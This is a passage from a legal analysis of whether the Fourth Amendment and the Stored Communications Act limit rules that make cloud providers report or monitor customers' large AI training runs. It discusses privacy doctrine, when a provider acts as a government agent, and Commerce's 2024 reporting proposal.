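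Encryption that prevents the provider from reading its customer's files weakens the comparison with *Miller*, where bank employees saw the checks in the ordinary course of business. Such a provider resembles the owner of a storage warehouse who has no key to the units. Encryption would also be good evidence that the developer regarded its weights as private, if a judge doubted that.

Lu describes a dispute over whether encryption alone can create an expectation of privacy. Kerr argued in 2001 that it could not, because encrypting a message is like writing it in a foreign language, and the Fourth Amendment had never stopped police from translating foreign-language messages. His critics replied that a good key, unlike a language, cannot be learned or guessed, so it works more like a lock. The critics' analogy seems better for a company that keeps its own keys.

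Encryption can hide a developer's model weights from the cloud provider, but the provider still knows how many chips the developer rented and for how long.

Contract terms can help either side. Amazon promises not to use customers' content without their consent, and Microsoft says it does not give governments encryption keys. Those promises suggest that customers have not shared their files in any ordinary sense. But providers usually also say in their terms that they will obey lawful orders, and in the Coinbase case Lipez counted such a warning against the customer.

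Before *Chatrie*, courts disagreed about whether accepting a provider's terms of service weakens a user's privacy protection. Lu contrasts two rulings. A California federal court found that a man had consented to a search of his cloud folders by accepting Microsoft's terms, while the Sixth Circuit held in *Warshak* that a provider's right to access emails did not make them any less private. *Chatrie* supports the Sixth Circuit's view, because the majority protected users' location data even though, as Alito pointed out, Google had told them it might share it with law enforcement.

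A developer renting 20,000 chips has probably had its lawyers negotiate the contract, unlike a phone user who scrolls past the terms. If the developer accepted a clause allowing the provider to send certain usage data to the government, a court could reasonably treat that as consent.

### Whether a company has this kind of privacy

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* concern individuals' privacy, and the opinions mention psychiatrists, political rallies and religious associations, which have little to do with a company training a model. Roberts distinguished phone locations from "corporate tax or payroll ledgers," and a court could conclude that nearly all commercial cloud records are more like those ledgers.

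That conclusion would probably be right for usage records. A developer that objects to revealing its chip-hours is protecting a commercial secret, and trade secret law or a confidentiality rule would address that concern more directly. If a lower threshold covered individual researchers, their claims would be a little stronger.

The conclusion is too broad for stored content. Officers generally need a warrant to enter a company's offices and copy its files, and it would be strange if the company lost that protection by moving the files to a rented server. However, an agency can often subpoena a company for its own business records.

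A court might therefore take a middle course and protect the developer's code from secret disclosure, but let an agency obtain it with a subpoena that the developer can contest. The developer would still have a chance to object that Miller lacked, because he learned too late that his banks had handed over his records.

Some of the training data may also concern other people. Lu notes that these datasets can contain health and financial information. These people have more personal privacy at stake than the developer, but the developer generally can't assert their Fourth Amendment rights, and they may never find out that officials looked at the data.

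The customers covered by the January 2024 proposal would face a further difficulty because they were all foreign, and it is uncertain how far the Fourth Amendment protects a foreign company's files. A US developer would therefore be a much better plaintiff. *Carpenter* also did not address collection for foreign affairs or national security.

### When a short report is still a search

After *Chatrie*, keeping a report short avoids Fourth Amendment trouble only if the facts it asks for come from unprotected records. Suppose a rule required the provider to say whether the training data for each large run includes the genomes of dangerous viruses. The provider could answer in a word, but it would have to look through the developer's stored content to do so. An officer who opens a front door and sees only a rug has still searched the house. The provider's review would probably be a search too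 if it was acting for the government, which is a separate question.

The government might cite *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), in which the Supreme Court held that a drug dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop was not a search, because it revealed only whether the driver had something illegal. The comparison would not work for a general reporting rule, because large training runs and most biological data are legal.

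Where each fact comes from therefore matters more than how many facts there are. A provider can work out the dates of a run, and a rough number of operations, from its billing totals. Its legal position would be much weaker if it had to inspect the developer's code to describe the developer's training practices. If it instead asked the developer and passed on the answer, the dispute would be about compelled reporting, as in *Shultz*.

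A report that counts as a search could still be lawful. Kagan described the warrant requirement as the general rule when officials are looking for evidence of a crime, so a report for regulatory purposes might need only to be reasonable. But the border cash order probably failed that test too.

### Searching a provider's archive

Kagan's concern about an all-encompassing database applies more to standing customer records than to a single threshold report. A reporting rule sets in advance which facts the agency will receive and when. With standing records, an official can decide years later which of the 40,000 customers to examine and for which dates.

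If the files contain only names and payment details, this makes little constitutional difference, because even the whole archive reveals nothing protected under *Miller*. The concern becomes serious if the provider must also keep years of dated connections or detailed usage logs. Officials could then ask for one afternoon of one customer's activity, and under *Chatrie* the small size of the request would not help them if the log was private.

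An agency looking for an unknown developer would be acting much like the police in *Chatrie*. To find every customer that used more than 60 million chip-hours in a year, the provider would have to check all 40,000 accounts, though it would return only one name. Gorsuch thought the government's search began when it compelled Google to look through its users' data.

If courts decide that usage totals are private, the agency would need a warrant for this request, and the Fourth Circuit's ruling may indicate whether it could get one. Chatrie argues that the first step of his warrant was like a general warrant because it let police look for people they did not yet suspect. The compute request would have a fixed cut-off, so it would avoid Jackson's objection to letting officers choose whom to pursue. But using a lot of compute is not in itself a crime, so the agency would have trouble showing probable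 cause.

In July 2025 Google began protecting its users more simply, by storing Location History on their own devices. It says it can no longer respond to geofence warrants for that data. A cloud provider could similarly delete its detailed logs once the customer has paid the bill. A rule requiring it to keep them would remove that option, as the January 2024 proposal would have done for connection logs. A drafter who wants standing records to stay within *Miller* should leave those logs out.

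An agency could also build its own archive from threshold reports. If a low threshold made the developer report most of its runs, after a few years officials could search a fairly complete history of its research.

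## Checking whether a monitoring duty makes the provider a government agent

A provider can report a training run above the threshold only if it knows about the run, so a reporting rule may lead it to start looking for such runs. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. If a provider searches a customer's files for its own reasons, the customer may have a claim for breach of contract but no constitutional claim. However, a court may treat the search as the government's own if the provider searched because the government told it to.

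### Drug tests on the railroads

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Rail unions challenged federal regulations that authorized private railroads to test employees for drugs and alcohol. The regulations overrode conflicting state laws, barred railroads from bargaining the tests away and did not let employees refuse. The Court called these features "clear indices of the Government's encouragement, endorsement, and participation," and held that the Fourth Amendment applied to the tests.

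A search by a government agent can still be lawful. *Fourth Amendment* (1990), a law journal article on the case, explains that the justices upheld the railroad tests as reasonable even though the regulations did not require a warrant, probable cause or any suspicion that an employee was impaired. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Governmental Drug Testing Programs*, the exception that covers such programs requires a "special need" that is unrelated to criminal law enforcement and outweighs a diminished expectation of privacy. An agency that wanted compute monitoring for safety reasons could make a similar argument, but it would be much weaker if the agency passed the results to prosecutors.

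*Skinner* requires courts to consider all the circumstances, and the appeals courts do so in different ways. According to Lu, the Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits ask whether the government knew of the search and acquiesced in it, and whether the company meant to help the government rather than itself. The First Circuit considers how far the government instigated and controlled the search, and whose interests the company mainly served. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits treat a company as a government agent if any one of three conditions is met: the company performed a public function, the government compelled it to act, or the two cooperated.

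A mandatory monitoring rule would probably be hardest to defend under the compulsion test, because a company's motives can't change the result under that test. In the Ninth Circuit, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have their headquarters, a provider could still argue that it wanted the information for its own purposes.

A company's search can count as a government search even when the company has its own motive for it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Andreas W. Rauch Sharak* (2026) describes an earlier case about a man who swallowed a bag that police thought contained heroin. Hospital staff had medical reasons for giving him a laxative, but an officer helped them do it, and the court held that this was a government search.

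### A duty to report without a duty to look

Courts have most often faced this question in cases about child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online services to report apparent abuse material they know about to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearing house that passes the reports to police. The statute expressly does not require providers to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for such material. Google scans for it anyway, and sent the center 547,875 reports in 2020, according to Judge Pan (2026) in *United States of America v. Stephen Johnson*.

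The Sixth Circuit's 2020 decision in *United States v. Miller* is unrelated to the 1976 bank case of the same name. It held that Google was not a government agent when it scanned a user's files, because the law compelled it only to report what it found. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached the same conclusion in February 2026 and listed five federal appeals courts that had relied on the statute's disclaimer. It added that courts had sided with the companies "seemingly without exception."

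The defendant in that case had to prove that Google acted for the government, although a company knows far more than its users about why it scans. Courts have also accepted thin evidence of a business motive. In one Seventh Circuit case that Lu describes, Facebook's bare statement that it had an independent business purpose was enough. If a compute rule ordered providers to monitor, a developer challenging it could more easily show that a provider acted for the government, because the developer could rely on the rule's text instead of having to prove the provider's motives.

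Congress could put the same disclaimer in a compute statute, but providers might then file few reports. Google has a strong commercial reason to find abuse material, since users would leave a service known for it. A cloud provider has no similar reason to look for large training runs, and in the worked case it earns $139 million from one. Lu suggests that providers could point to their acceptable-use policies as evidence of an independent purpose. But the policies she describes prohibit illegal or harmful uses, and training a large model does not by itself violate them.

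### Files that nobody at the company had opened

Under the private-search doctrine, officers can repeat a search that a company made for its own reasons, but they may need a warrant to look further than the company did. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The agents could look inside again without a warrant because there was "a virtual certainty" that they would find nothing else of significance. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), someone opened a misdelivered package of films and saw only the drawings and descriptions on the boxes. The FBI needed a warrant to project the films.

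Abuse-material cases are harder because a computer often does the looking. Google's reviewers view an image once, and its software then computes a hash, a short string of characters that serves as the file's fingerprint. When another user uploads a file with a matching hash, Google may report it without anyone opening it. Federal appeals courts have split three to three on whether an officer may then open the file without a warrant:

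| Court | Case | May officers open a matched file that no employee viewed? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | No |
| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | No |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | Yes |

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software had found a match for one attachment to an email, but the national center opened the email and three other attachments as well. Then-Judge Gorsuch, writing for the Tenth Circuit, held that this went beyond AOL's search. He treated the center as part of the government or its agent, despite its nonprofit status. Sending compute reports through a private clearing house would therefore not necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment.

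In the Fourth Circuit's case, Google had matched 156 files in Nico Lowers's account, and its reviewers had opened 31 of them. A Virginia detective opened at least three of the others without a warrant. In *United States of America v. Nico Aaron Lowers*, Judge Thacker (2026) held that this was an unlawful search. If Google's reviewers had seen those images at all, they had seen a stranger's copies, and she did not think looking at one person's files could reduce another person's privacy. The government also offered no evidence that the matching was reliable.

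The government argued that Google had warned users it might scan their files. Thacker compared those users to hotel guests, who expect a housekeeper to come in but not the police. The law firm ZwillGen's *Fourth Circuit Clarifies Two Important Points for Providers* (2026) concludes that a provider can't rely on its terms of service when it hands over customers' content, and must still insist on legal process. That would help a developer whose contract lets the provider check its machines for abuse.

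Judge Newsom (2026), in *United States of America v. Richard Edward Brillhart*, answered Thacker four months later. He argued that software computes a hash from the file's contents, so a hash is unlike the labels on the film boxes. A match therefore shows that a reviewer has already seen the same image, and the officer learns nothing important by opening it. His answer is convincing for exact copies, at least where, as in *Brillhart*, the government has given the court evidence of accuracy. Pan's case involved software that could also flag altered or partial copies of a video. She knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match, and decided the appeal on other grounds.

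The U.S. Supreme Court may settle the split. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly awaited decision SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026) describes the case of Michael Gasper, whose video Snapchat reported without anyone there viewing it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in January 2026, and he petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court in April. The Court's docket for *Michael Joseph Gasper v. Wisconsin* (2026) shows that it asked the state for a response and scheduled the petition for its September 28 conference.

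A provider that used software to flag suspicious training runs would be in a weaker position than Google under either line of cases. Newsom relied on a person having already seen the same image, but nobody has already seen a new training run. The software could only estimate what the customer was doing from patterns of use. If the provider's staff did not check, officers who opened the developer's code or data would go well beyond any private search.

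### Four monitoring duties

Whether the provider is a government agent matters only if the customer has a protected interest in what the provider examines, as Powell's opinion in the 1976 bank case implies. Stored content is probably protected and usage totals probably are not, so a finding of agency could be decisive for a duty to examine stored content but make no difference for a duty to report usage totals.

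| Duty | Example from the worked case | Is the provider an agent? | Does the customer have a protected interest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report a run it knows of | The developer describes its plans while negotiating for 20,000 chips | Probably not | Probably not |
| Add up billing data it already holds | The provider flags any account above 60 million chip-hours a year | Arguable | Probably not |
| Install new metering | The provider measures each chip's operations and its traffic with other chips | Likely | Unsettled |
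| Inspect the workload or data | The provider reads code or training data to see what the model is for | Almost certain | Probably |

A duty to report known runs resembles the duty in the abuse-material statute, as long as the law doesn't punish providers for failing to investigate. Lu thinks the January 2024 proposal would not have made providers government agents, because it required them to report what they knew but not to monitor actively. Her reading fits the reporting section on its own, but the proposal also penalized willful ignorance and required providers to describe their detection tools each year. A provider without such tools might well have felt pressure to get some, and a court could see that pressure as the kind of encouragement that mattered in *Skinner*.

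A drafter could reduce this pressure by letting providers report based on appearances. The abuse-material statute covers "apparent" violations and protects providers that report in good faith, so they do not have to establish a child's exact age before reporting. A compute rule could similarly let a provider report a contract for 20,000 chips over five months without finding out what the customer planned to run.

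Adding up bills requires the provider to look for something, so a court applying the compulsion test strictly might call the provider a government agent. That would probably make no difference, because the provider would be examining its own accounts. A company must also search its own records to answer a subpoena, and courts usually ask whether the demand is reasonable, not whether the company has searched its customers. In the worked case, the developer uses 480,000 chip-hours a day, so its account would reach 60 million chip-hours on day 125. The provider could report the run about three weeks before it passed 10^26 operations.

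Billing records give only a rough count of operations. An agency that wanted a more accurate count would be tempted to require metering, which would probably make the provider a government agent. According to Lu, providers already monitor their machines for performance and security, so they would still have a business reason to collect the data if a rule relied on those existing measurements. She thinks it would be hard to claim a purely private purpose for detailed monitoring that began only because a law required it.

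The developer would still have to show that the metering revealed something private, which would be easier with detailed logs than with totals. The developer could add a property argument if the provider had to run monitoring software inside the developer's rented machines. Measuring power or network traffic on the provider's own equipment, by contrast, would not touch anything of the developer's.

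The government could also defend metering as a reasonable search. Maine requires lobster boats with federal permits to carry GPS trackers, and the First Circuit upheld the requirement in November 2025 as an administrative search, a category that covers some regulatory inspections. One of the lobstermen asked the Supreme Court to review the decision in a petition that appears in SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on March 23, 2026* (2026). He objects that the tracker runs even when he isn't fishing commercially, and argues that the decision conflicts with those of two other circuits. A meter that recorded only commercial chip use would be easier to defend than a tracker that also follows a boat owner's private trips.

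If a rule required the provider to inspect the developer's code or data, the provider could hardly deny acting for the government. Judge Randolph, who agreed with the result in Pan's case, noted that in *Chatrie* the government had, in Gorsuch's words, "enlisted Google to search," whereas Google scans for abuse material by choice. A compulsory inspection would be like the search in *Chatrie*. It would also cover every customer the provider had to check, including those whose runs turned out to be small. The government would then need either warrants, which it could rarely get without suspicion, or a special need strong enough to justify inspecting lawful businesses' private files.

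Proving that the provider acted as a government agent might not help a criminal defendant much. Lowers's conviction stood because police had found the evidence against him months later and through several intervening steps. In Pan's case, the court assumed that a detective had violated the Fourth Amendment but let prosecutors use the evidence, partly because the detective had relied in good faith on a magistrate judge's advice. A developer not facing prosecution has no evidence to exclude, so it would do better to seek an injunction before the inspections begin.

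### Storing records without analyzing them

Keeping standing customer records is less likely to make the provider a government agent, because the provider stores them without looking for anything. It asks each of the 40,000 customers for a name and payment details, checks the answers and files them. A court might say it does this for the government, but under *Shultz* and the 1976 *Miller* decision the customer would still have no claim.

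The same issue arises if an official orders the provider to search the archive for large users, as Google had to search its records in *Chatrie*. But that order would be a specific demand that the provider could ask a court to review before complying, whereas a monitoring duty would apply to every customer continuously without a judge's approval.

A retention rule can also require the provider to create new records. If the provider had to start logging each chip's activity so that officials could ask for the logs later, this would be much like new metering, except that officials would learn nothing until they obtained a log. The developer could argue that the provider became an agent when it began recording, but under *Shultz* the developer would probably have to wait to make that claim until someone asked for the log.

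## Checking the statutes that protect customer records

Even when the Fourth Amendment does not protect a developer's name and billing totals from the government, a statute may. The SCA, which Congress passed ten years after *Miller*, protects customer records even when customers gave the provider the information voluntarily. It is therefore a serious obstacle to a rule that makes providers report training runs. Because it does not stop customers from disclosing their own information, it is almost irrelevant to a rule that makes developers report their own runs.

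### Does the SCA cover a company that rents out chips?

The SCA regulates two kinds of business. Electronic communication services, such as email companies, let people send and receive messages. Remote computing services offer the public "computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system (U.S. Code, *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, 2018). The provider in the worked case seems to fit the second definition, because it sells processing and the developer reaches the chips over the internet. *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* (Salgado and Litt, 2024) points out that Commerce described the cloud services in its January 2024 proposal in very similar terms. Richard Salgado once directed Google's work on law enforcement and information security, and Robert Litt was general counsel to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

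The law's history supports the same reading. The Senate committee behind the 1986 bill described hospitals, banks and other businesses that shared time on an outside company's computers. Renting chips by the hour resembles that arrangement, probably more closely than much of today's online storage does.

Still, no court appears to have decided whether renting out bare chips makes a company a remote computing service. Lawyers have similar doubts about AI chatbots. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, speakers on a 2026 conference panel thought the SCA probably covered many of them, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the statute's definitions are outdated. In *The Next Generation Privacy Act*, Kerr (2013) listed the SCA's limited coverage among the ways technology had made the law obsolete. He wanted Congress to adopt one rule for all content that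 a company holds remotely for a customer.

The words "to the public" could matter more than the meaning of "processing." A provider with 40,000 customers clearly sells to the public, but a company that builds one data center for one developer under a private contract might not. A landlord that supplies only a building and electricity, while the developer owns the chips, doesn't sell processing at all. Some of the largest training runs may take place under arrangements like these, and requiring those companies to report would then not conflict with the SCA.

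### What a provider may not tell the government

Section 2702(a)(3) bars a covered provider from knowingly giving any governmental entity "a record or other information pertaining to" a customer. Congress added this wording in 2001. The bar applies to disclosures to state and local agencies as well as federal ones, and it does not depend on how sensitive the information is. It therefore protects the number of chips a developer rents as well as the developer's credit card number.

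The main exceptions allow a provider to disclose customer records:

- in response to the kinds of legal process listed in section 2703
- with the customer's consent
- where disclosure is necessarily incident to providing the service, or to protecting the provider's own rights or property
- where the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay
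- in a report of apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children
- to anyone other than a governmental entity

Under a separate, stricter ban, a remote computing service may not reveal stored content, even to private parties, unless an exception applies. The ban covers communications the customer sent electronically and material "created by means of computer processing" of those communications. Model weights seem to fit this description fairly well, because the provider's machines produced them by processing data the developer uploaded, but a court would first have to accept that training data counts as a communication.

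The developer could lose this protection through its contract. The ban binds a remote computing service only if the provider holds the content solely to store or process it and has no authority to open it to provide other services. The ban might therefore not cover a customer's files if the contract lets the provider study them to improve its own products.

### What each kind of legal process can obtain

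Officials can require a provider to disclose customer information, but the legal process they need depends on which information they want. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* sets out three main levels of process.

The government needs only an administrative, grand jury or trial subpoena to obtain a short list of basic facts about a customer. The list includes the customer's name and address, telephone connection records or session times and durations, the length of service and types of service used, a subscriber number or "temporarily assigned network address," and the means and source of payment.

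For other records that aren't content, officials generally need a court order under section 2703(d). They must give "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. Prosecutors used such an order to get Timothy Carpenter's phone location records.

Officials can get a warrant for content. The statute also still lets them use a subpoena or a section 2703(d) order for content held by a remote computing service, if they notify the customer first or have grounds to delay the notice. After *Warshak* and *Chatrie*, officials who relied on a subpoena or order would probably face a strong Fourth Amendment challenge.

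| Information in the worked case | Process the SCA appears to require |
|---|---|
| Developer's name, address and telephone number | Subpoena |
| Card, bank account or wallet used to pay | Subpoena |
| Start date of the account and type of service rented | Subpoena |
| Contact email address | Probably a subpoena |
| Dated log of IP addresses | Disputed: subpoena or court order |
| Beneficial owners | Probably a court order |
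| Copies of documents used to verify identity | Probably a court order |
| Number of chips, chip-hours and amount billed | Court order |
| Estimated operations and dates of the run | Court order, or a warrant if they come from content |
| Detailed usage logs | Court order |
| Training practices, security policies and past breaches | Court order, or a warrant if they come from content |
| Training data, code and weights | Warrant |

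The records in the identity file fall under more than one level of statutory protection. The statutory list of records available by subpoena does not mention beneficial owners, so a subpoena that gets the developer's name may not get the names of the people behind it. The list also covers the "means and source" of payment but not the amount, so an official could learn which bank account paid a $139 million bill without learning how large the bill was.

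Commenters disagreed about the log of IP addresses. BSA (2024), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, classed it as basic customer information. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil liberties group, thought officials might need a court order to get it. BSA's reading seems closer to the statute's text, which mentions session times and temporary network addresses. The Center has a better case where the log records every administrative action, because those entries describe what the customer did during a session.

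BSA also raised a difficulty with facts about the training run. The law defines content to include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. If the provider learned how the developer was training its model by reading the developer's files, its summary of those files would probably count as content. A count of operations that the provider worked out from its own meters would be an ordinary record.

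### An agency with no crime to investigate

Usage totals are among the least protected facts in the worked case under the Fourth Amendment, but the SCA requires an agency to have a court order to get them from the provider. A judge can issue that order only for a criminal investigation. Training a large model is not a crime, so an agency that only wants to know how much compute a developer used may have no legal process for getting the answer from the provider without the developer's consent.

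Basic facts are easier to get because any administrative subpoena that a statute authorizes is enough, even if it does not concern a crime. The Defense Production Act expressly mentions subpoenas, so Commerce could probably use one to obtain the name and payment details behind a particular account.

Commerce would have more trouble finding an account it did not know about. A subpoena for the identity file of every customer billed for more than 60 million chip-hours would survive a customer's objection under *Miller*, and most of the facts it covered would be on the statutory list. But any name the provider returned would also reveal that the customer had exceeded 60 million chip-hours, which is a usage record. The developer could argue that Commerce had used a subpoena to get information available only by court order. Commerce could avoid this argument by requesting the basic facts about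 all 40,000 customers, but those facts would not show which of them was training a large model.

A provider might be able to report how many of its customers used more than 10^26 operations in the past year, without naming them. A count is harder to describe as a record pertaining to a customer, although a count of one comes close if everybody in the industry can guess who the customer is. An agency would at least learn from the count whether large runs were taking place.

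Officials who already suspect a particular customer can also require the provider to preserve the customer's existing records for 90 days, and for 90 more if they renew the request, while they seek a subpoena or order. BSA proposed that providers keep customer files for no more than 90 days after an account closed, instead of the two years Commerce wanted. Its proposal would give investigators less time to notice a suspicious account, but they could still have the records preserved for an account they had noticed.

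### Notice, damages and corporate customers

The SCA does not require officials to tell a customer that they have obtained its non-content records. They must give notice when they use a subpoena or court order to obtain content, but they can delay it for up to 90 days at a time if, for example, notice might lead someone to destroy evidence. They don't have to give notice when they use a warrant.

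The provider may itself tell the customer about the demand unless a court forbids it. A developer renting 20,000 chips could reasonably ask for a contract that requires the provider to do so. Officials can ask a judge for a gag order if they have reason to believe notice would endanger someone or seriously harm an investigation. In 2025, the D.C. Circuit held that prosecutors may not decide for themselves which subpoenas to keep secret, because the statute gives that decision to a court, as *DC Circuit Strikes Down Social Media Subpoena Gag Order* explains.

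The SCA gives customers no procedure for challenging a demand for non-content records, even if they learn of it. It lets them challenge only certain demands for content, and they must object within 14 days of notice. For non-content records, the provider can ask the judge to narrow a section 2703(d) order that is unusually large or burdensome.

A customer can sue a provider that knowingly breaks the rules. The customer can recover its losses and any profit the provider made from the violation, with a minimum of $1,000, and a court can add punitive damages if the violation was willful. The customer can also ask for an order stopping further disclosures. But a provider has a complete defense if it relied in good faith on a warrant, a grand jury subpoena or a "statutory authorization." The customer can sue the United States only for willful violations.

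These are the only judicial remedies for a violation that is not also unconstitutional, so a defendant generally can't exclude evidence merely because officials broke the SCA. A developer worried about regulation rather than prosecution has little need to exclude evidence and would benefit much more from an order against further disclosure.

The SCA protects companies as much as individuals. It refers to any "subscriber or customer," and the definitions it borrows from federal wiretapping law treat a corporation as a person. Its protection therefore doesn't depend on whether a company has the kind of privacy that *Carpenter* protects, which is in doubt.

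The SCA doesn't exclude foreign customers either. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that it protected a foreign citizen's emails stored in the United States. The foreign customers covered by the January 2024 proposal could therefore probably rely on the SCA even if a court doubted that they had Fourth Amendment rights.

### The objection to Commerce's reporting rule

Commerce's proposal would have required providers to report customers and their training runs without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Salgado and Litt wrote that the SCA appeared to prohibit the disclosures the proposal required, and that Commerce had not acknowledged the issue. The Center for Democracy & Technology told Commerce that the reporting section would "compel violations" of the SCA. It said Commerce should drop that section or apply it only to companies the SCA does not cover.

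Industry groups agreed. BSA found that every field in the proposed report would need some form of legal process, and added that Commerce's power to demand further information had the same problem. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, also objected under the SCA. These groups represent companies that would have had to report, so they had a commercial reason to object. But a civil liberties group and a former senior intelligence lawyer reached the same conclusion, and it follows quite directly from the text.

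The Center for Democracy & Technology had no such objection to the record-keeping half of the proposal, because a provider that collects and stores an identity file has not disclosed anything to the government. It still considered the requirement intrusive, partly because providers would have to distinguish foreign customers from Americans and might keep copies of Americans' passports to prove they had checked. It wanted providers to destroy those copies promptly after verification.

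SIIA also argued that the connection logs would amount to using a pen register, because they would record IP addresses continuously. Federal law generally forbids using a pen register without a court order. This argument seems weaker than the SCA objection. The pen register law has exceptions for a provider that is operating its service, protecting it from abuse or acting with the user's consent, and cloud companies already have ordinary reasons to log who connects. The argument would be stronger if a provider started keeping a log solely because the government required it.

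### Can emergency powers override the SCA?

Commerce based the proposal on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president regulate certain foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. Salgado and Litt answered that an executive order or regulation cannot override a statute, and that the general terms of the 1977 law do not displace the later, more specific SCA. Congress did not write an exception for declared emergencies into the SCA.

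The SCA's emergency exception does not help Commerce, because a foreign company signing a contract for chips would rarely put anyone in immediate danger. The exception also only permits providers to disclose records, and a rule requiring disclosure in every case would take away their judgment about whether there was an emergency.

Commerce has a better argument than this exchange suggests. The 1977 law explicitly lets the president require people to keep full records of the transactions it covers and to report information about them. The Treasury already uses this power to make US companies report property they have frozen under sanctions. If the SCA prevented a cloud company from reporting a customer under the 1977 law, it might also prevent some of those sanctions reports, and a judge might hesitate to accept that result.

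Even so, Commerce would probably lose. Courts usually prefer a reading that leaves both statutes in force, and both can operate if Commerce orders providers to keep records and then uses a subpoena to get the basic facts. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies and data centers, also doubted that the 1977 law lets Commerce regulate the transmission of information or dealings solely between Americans. If that is right, the reporting duty might exceed Commerce's powers in some cases even without the SCA.

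A provider facing such a rule might file the report and leave any legal challenge to others. BSA noted that the proposal carried fines of up to $1 million and prison terms of up to 20 years. A provider that complied could say it had relied in good faith on statutory authorization, and the 1977 law separately protects people who comply with its regulations. The developer might therefore be unable to recover damages even if the rule was unlawful. It would do better to ask a court to set the rule aside before the provider filed the report.

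### Consent in the rental contract

The proposal did not require customers' consent, but Commerce could rewrite it so that providers could rent large amounts of compute only to customers who agreed to reporting. The SCA requires only "lawful consent," but a neighboring section of federal law on video rentals requires informed, written consent on a separate form and limits advance consent to two years. Congress evidently knew how to impose stricter conditions, so an ordinary contract clause may be enough under the SCA.

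The clause would probably bind the developer in the worked case, whose lawyers would negotiate the contract. But the developer could argue that it had no real choice if every US provider had to include the same clause. A court might also think that an agency should not be able to avoid a statutory ban by ordering companies to obtain waivers of it. No ruling appears to settle the question for a scheme like this one.

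Consent works less well for small customers who click through standard terms, and for contracts already in force. SIIA warned that providers would have to renegotiate those contracts, and that foreign customers would be reluctant to reveal confidential details of their training. A threshold of 10^26 operations would limit these problems to a handful of contracts, while a threshold of 10^24 would require providers to ask many more customers for consent.

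### Changing the law or asking the developer

Congress could remove the conflict by including a one-sentence exception to the SCA in a statute on compute, which could also list the fields a provider may disclose. It added a similar exception when it required online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material. That exception also weakens Commerce's position, since it suggests that Congress did not think a reporting duty was enough by itself to lift the ban.

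A state could not solve the problem this way, because its agencies are governmental entities under the SCA and a state law cannot create an exception to a federal one.

It might be simpler for providers to report runs to a private industry clearing house, which could pass the reports on to Commerce, because the SCA lets providers give non-content records to private parties. But if the government required both steps, a developer could argue, citing Gorsuch's reasoning in *Ackerman*, that the clearing house was part of the government.

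BSA preferred to have foreign customers report their own compute use, with the provider only checking that the customer had filed its notice. This fits the SCA well, because the customer can freely disclose its own information and the provider sends nothing to Commerce. The provider could refuse to start a five-month rental until the customer produced a receipt for the notice.

If a customer doesn't file a notice, the provider can't tell Commerce without disclosing customer information, but if it only refuses service, Commerce may never learn of the attempt. A customer could also falsely report 5×10^25 operations instead of 10^26, and the provider might see from its billing records that the figure was too low but be unable to tell Commerce. A consent clause limited to missing or false notices would solve most of these problems, and a customer would find it harder to object to than a clause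 covering everything the provider knows.

Self-reporting also relies on a foreign company obeying a US agency, whereas the provider at least has offices and assets in the United States. This is much less of a concern for American developers, whom Commerce can reach directly, and Commerce's September 2024 proposal already relied on self-reporting for them.

### Why bank reports escape their privacy statute

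Banks can report customers' cash transactions without a similar problem because Congress wrote their privacy statute differently. Congress passed that statute, the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, in response to *Miller*. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records must generally use a subpoena, a warrant, a formal written request or the customer's authorization. If it uses a subpoena or written request, it must usually notify the customer and explain why it wants the records. The customer then has 10 days after personal delivery of the notice, or 14 days after mailing, to ask a court to block the demand.

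The act gives customers the notice that Mitch Miller never received, but it would not have helped him, because Congress exempted grand jury subpoenas from most of its requirements. It also covers only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, so it would not protect a corporation training a large model.

The act's most important provision for reporting rules is an express exemption. The act does not allow a bank to withhold information that a federal statute, or a rule made under one, requires it to report. This exemption clearly covers the cash reports upheld in *Shultz*, but the SCA has no similar provision.

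| | Right to Financial Privacy Act | SCA |
|---|---|---|
| Customers it protects | Individuals and partnerships of up to five people | Any customer, including a corporation |
| Agencies it restricts | Federal | Federal, state and local |
| Notice of an administrative subpoena for records | Usually required | Not required |
| Customer's own procedure to contest it | Yes | No, except for some demands for content |
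| Reports required by federal law | Exempt | No general exemption |

The bank statute therefore protects customers better when an agency requests their records, while the SCA protects them better when their provider would have to report automatically. Probably no one planned this difference. Bank reports were already routine in 1978, so Congress had to allow for them. In 1986, no one was asking computer companies to send the government regular reports about their customers.

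A court could take that history as a reason to excuse compute reports, on the theory that Congress had not considered them. But Congress has amended the SCA's list of exceptions several times since, and it could have added an exemption like the one for banks. Drafters who compare compute reports to cash reports should account for that exemption, which covers cash reports but not compute reports. *Shultz* may resolve the constitutional objection, but it was decided before either privacy statute was enacted, so it does not resolve the statutory objection.

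### National security letters

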